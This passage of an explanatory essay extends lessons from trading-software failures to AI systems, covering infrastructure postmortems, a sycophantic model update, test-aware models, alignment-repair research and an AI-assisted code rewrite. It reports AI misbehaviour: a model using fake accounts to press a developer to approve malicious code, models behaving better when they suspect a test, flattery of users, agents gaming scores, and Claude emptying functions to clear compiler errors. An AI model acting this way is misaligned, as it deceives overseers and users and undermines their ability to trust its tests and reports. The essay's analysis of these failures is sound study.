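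Better code would not have prevented this, because the software sold what the trader had told it to sell. The case also allows an unusually direct comparison between limits and alerts, since the automatic controls immediately stopped more than half of a huge order, while the person who got the alert let the rest through. A better alert might have worked, but Ullman's credit-card example makes alerts look more reliable than they are. A cardholder gets one question about one purchase, whereas a trader may get hundreds of warnings and be used to dismissing them.

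### The cost of false stops

An unusually busy day can trigger an automatic limit, just as a fault can. If the limit stops a market maker by mistake, customers' orders go unfilled, and the firm may be left holding shares it meant to resell. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, many firms' systems paused automatically as prices fell. The pauses protected those firms but left the market with fewer buyers. That afternoon, though, an automatic five-second pause at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in an important stock-index contract for everyone, and prices steadied soon afterwards.

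Limits also take time to check, and fast traders dislike even tiny delays. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed nine trading firms for a study published in 2012 and found that most applied fewer checks to some strategies to make them faster. One of the firms had twice lost control of an algorithm. As Ullman would have predicted, the second failure came from a bug that the firm's programmers had introduced while fixing the cause of the first.

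How tight a limit should be depends on what a false stop costs. If a firm expected a loss like Knight's once in 20 years, a limit that prevented it would save about $23 million a year on average. The limit would be worth having even if it caused 20 false stops a year at $1 million each, but not if it caused one every trading day. In that case, the firm would need a higher limit. Knight could have set its own limit a hundred times higher, at $200 million, and still have stopped the router in less than a minute and a half at the average rate.

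Stopping is also much easier for a trading firm than for an aircraft. Flight-control software has to keep working until the plane lands, which is a good reason to spend heavily on making it correct. A trading firm can usually stop its router, though it will lose some business. The software limit that stops the router may have bugs too, but it only has to add up positions and compare the total with a threshold. A program that small is a good candidate for Dewar's methods or a proof.

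## What the argument implies for AI systems

In 2017 Ullman published *Life in Code*, a collection of essays, and talked about it with Morgan Meis for Literary Hub. She wanted the general public to learn something about programming, though she didn't expect most people to do it for a living. They would then see that code is written by people with biases and that it "can be changed by human beings".

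She was gloomier a year later, when Andrew Smith quoted her in The Guardian's *Franken-algorithms* (2018) as saying that software enters "a code universe which no one can fully understand" and that people have in some ways lost agency. She dismissed the idea that Facebook could simply change its algorithms, saying that the company sets them off and "they learn and change and run themselves".

In 2017 Ullman was mainly talking about code that people write, and in 2018 about programs that learn from data. She overstated her case about Facebook, which can switch an algorithm off or change what it learns to maximize. But correcting one thing a program has learned is much harder than correcting a line of code.

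### Written rules and learned numbers

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, gave Smith the example of recognizing a stop sign. Nobody knows how to write rules for this, so programmers write a general program that learns from examples. This produces a trained model, a large set of numbers that the program adjusts little by little until the model's answers are good enough. A model like Claude has billions of these numbers.

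An AI product still contains plenty of ordinary code. This code sends the user's message to a server, runs the model and picks words from the model's output. Ullman's points about modules, interfaces and repairs apply to all of it.

An AI model is a black box in a stronger sense than the software Ullman describes. Vendors hid that software's code from buyers, but their own programmers could read it. A model's makers can look at every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Engard's open-source remedy therefore helps less with AI, because people who download an open model can test it but can't read it like a program. Faults are also harder to locate and correct. In Knight's case, the SEC could point to the counter that Power Peg had lost. If a model flatters people, there is usually no faulty line to correct, because many numbers contribute to the flattery and also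 affect the model's other behavior.

Testing every case is also even less feasible for a language model than for conventional software. A program with sixty on-off settings has about 10^18 possible combinations, while a ten-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10^47 possible versions. Many inputs are far longer than that, since people also send Claude whole books.

The failure isn't always in the learned part, though. Smith's article opens with Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018 after its software repeatedly changed its classification of her. Smith thought we might never know the real reason. The US National Transportation Safety Board published an explanation the following year. Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and it ignored an object's earlier movements whenever it reclassified the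 object. Both were design decisions that engineers could change.

### Three faults around Claude

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping faults in the software and servers around the model.

On 5 August a router began sending some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a different version of the service. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load among its servers raised the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Once the router had sent a user's message to the wrong server, it tended to send their later messages there too.

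Another fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The remaining fault was in how Claude chose its words. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate program picks one of the most likely. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these candidates. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method drop the most likely word. If the right word has a probability of 90 percent and the runner-up 5 percent, dropping the right word raises the runner-up's probability to 50 percent and leaves the other 50 percent to less likely words.

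Anthropic's engineers had found a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. This closely fits Ullman's warning about repairs. Like the bug in her novel, this one appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

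Anthropic's tests missed all this for weeks, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Chance variation in test scores can also hide a small fault. Suppose a model usually gets 800 questions right out of 1,000, and chance moves the score by a dozen or so between runs. A fault that spoils 0.8 percent of answers affects eight questions, which nobody would notice. A fault that spoils 16 percent would be obvious, but only if the test ran on the servers customers were using, and Anthropic was not running its quality tests continuously on those. Knight had a similar problem with its eighth server. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read.

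Anthropic corrected the routing, undid the other changes and switched to an exact method of finding the most likely words. It also promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. He had a point, because a unit test could check that the most likely word survives the selection without anyone judging Claude's prose. But the old method failed only with certain combinations of settings, so the test would have had to include one of them.

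More complaints followed in 2026. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), a programmer's commentary, reports that the company traced a month of them to three changes in its coding products. One was a single line in the model's standing instructions that lowered the model's score on an evaluation by three percent.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's case was different because the fault was in the model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

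OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

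Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose there are two signals, one for honesty and one for users' approval. An honest answer scores 8 for honesty and 5 for approval, and a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 5.8. Now suppose two proposed changes each raise the weight of approval by 15 percentage points. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, by 6.95 to 6.4. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

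OpenAI did test the combined model. It did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and user-test results and released it. The company's published rules for its models discouraged flattery, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch a model measured flattery.

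By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI didn't have to find the cause before doing this, which counts against Doug Hill's view that people are not in control of their technologies.

An automatic limit like the one Knight needed would have been hard to design for flattery. Knight's router could have added up its positions in dollars, but flattery has no comparable unit. The obvious measure was users' approval, which was rising.

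OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would block a launch over behavior problems, even if it couldn't measure them precisely. It also accepted that "our evals won't catch everything", which is close to what Ullman said about testing in 2012.

### When a model suspects a test

Ullman's argument assumes that a program at least behaves the same way in a test as in real use. A trained model may not, because it can detect signs that it is being tested.

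XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer ones behaved better, but they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models knowing they were being tested.

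Awareness of being tested could make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects 95 percent of tests, the testers will see misbehavior in only 0.5 percent of them, and running more tests won't help. If the model suspects a test just as often in ordinary use, 0.5 percent is also its rate of misbehavior there, so the testers need to know how often that happens.

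Ordinary software can also do this. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognized emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them. Someone had written that code on purpose, and investigators could look for it. A model might learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it, and investigators would have no such code to find.

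Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behavior that goes against their developers' intentions. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) admits that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

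METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so its review checked the reasoning and ran no new tests. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing. If the reviewers are right, the reassurance won't last, because models keep getting more capable.

### Repairing known failures

The evidence is more encouraging for failures that people can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open models with two to seven billion parameters. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, run it for about half an hour on one chip and send the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agent could see the scores but not the test questions.

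The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model answers honestly 60 percent of the time and training raises this to 90 percent, the method scores 75 percent, because it gained 30 of the possible 40 points. The researchers used a geometric mean to combine the scores from each problem's three to five tests, so a method that makes no progress on one test gets zero for that problem, however well it does on the rest.

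| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
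| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The improvements carried over to a test that the agents had no information about, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers tackled. That comparison favors the agents because they made about 150 attempts per problem and could learn from the results, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents made the least progress on reducing sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update.

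Ullman would have asked whether the repairs broke anything else. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's ability to do mathematics, recall general knowledge or follow instructions, and all the winning methods passed. The check was fairly forgiving, because a method failed only if the margin of error around the model's new score lay entirely below the margin around its old score. On a 500-question test, a model that had scored near 60 percent could lose about eight points and the method would still pass. The researchers acknowledge that the methods may have harmed abilities the study did not measure.

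Fixing one kind of misbehavior can also make another worse. When Chen and colleagues moved on to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore had an agent work on all ten failures together. They rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model refuse harmless requests more often or made it more aware of being tested. The winning solution closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. They ruled out several other attempts because of their side effects, so Ullman's warning about repairs applies to trained models too, though testers can catch some of the damage.

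The researchers used AI to check the agents' work, which is roughly what Ullman wanted for trading. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

All of this depends on having a test for the failure. Before April 2025, OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, so agents like these would have had no test result to improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) warns that handing alignment research to AI could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues cite this paper and agree that their own results may not extend to problems where a fallible person has to judge the answer.

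### Code written by AI

AI also writes a great deal of ordinary code, which might make Ullman's problem better or worse. Jarred Sumner's conversion of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, is a good test because he published so much about it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner thought three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

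He wanted to eliminate bugs in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Zig relies on programmers to avoid these bugs by being careful. Rust, the new language, has a compiler that rejects most code that could cause them, which rules out many of them before anyone runs a test.

About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others, which saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, had to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the code, but mostly he watched the process and corrected it. At one stage Claude was getting rid of compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones, and he had to change its instructions.

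The most important safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which has about 60,000 tests and more than a million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed the suite on all six combinations of operating system and chip, with no tests skipped or deleted. By July the new version was running inside Anthropic's coding tool, where Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust files.

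The rewrite still introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, or about one for every 41,000 lines of new code. It also fixed 128 old bugs, a much better record than Ullman's account of repairs would suggest. Automated tools later ran Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times with unusual inputs, which led to about 15 more fixes.

Some of the 19 bugs show why a million checks were not enough. In one, Claude had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of the released program, so the code worked only in the version programmers use for debugging. In another, Claude left a temporary number in the code, which cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached the new limit and triggered an old mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig code. As with Power Peg, a change elsewhere made a harmless old fault dangerous,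 but this time Rust stopped the program before it could write to the wrong part of memory.

Bun was also an unusually favorable case, because the old program showed what the new one should do and years of work had gone into the tests. A firm that asks AI to write a new trading system has no such program or tests, and has to decide for itself what the system must never do. But AI could have helped Knight with the smaller job of testing or deleting unused code, which its programmers may not have thought worth their time.
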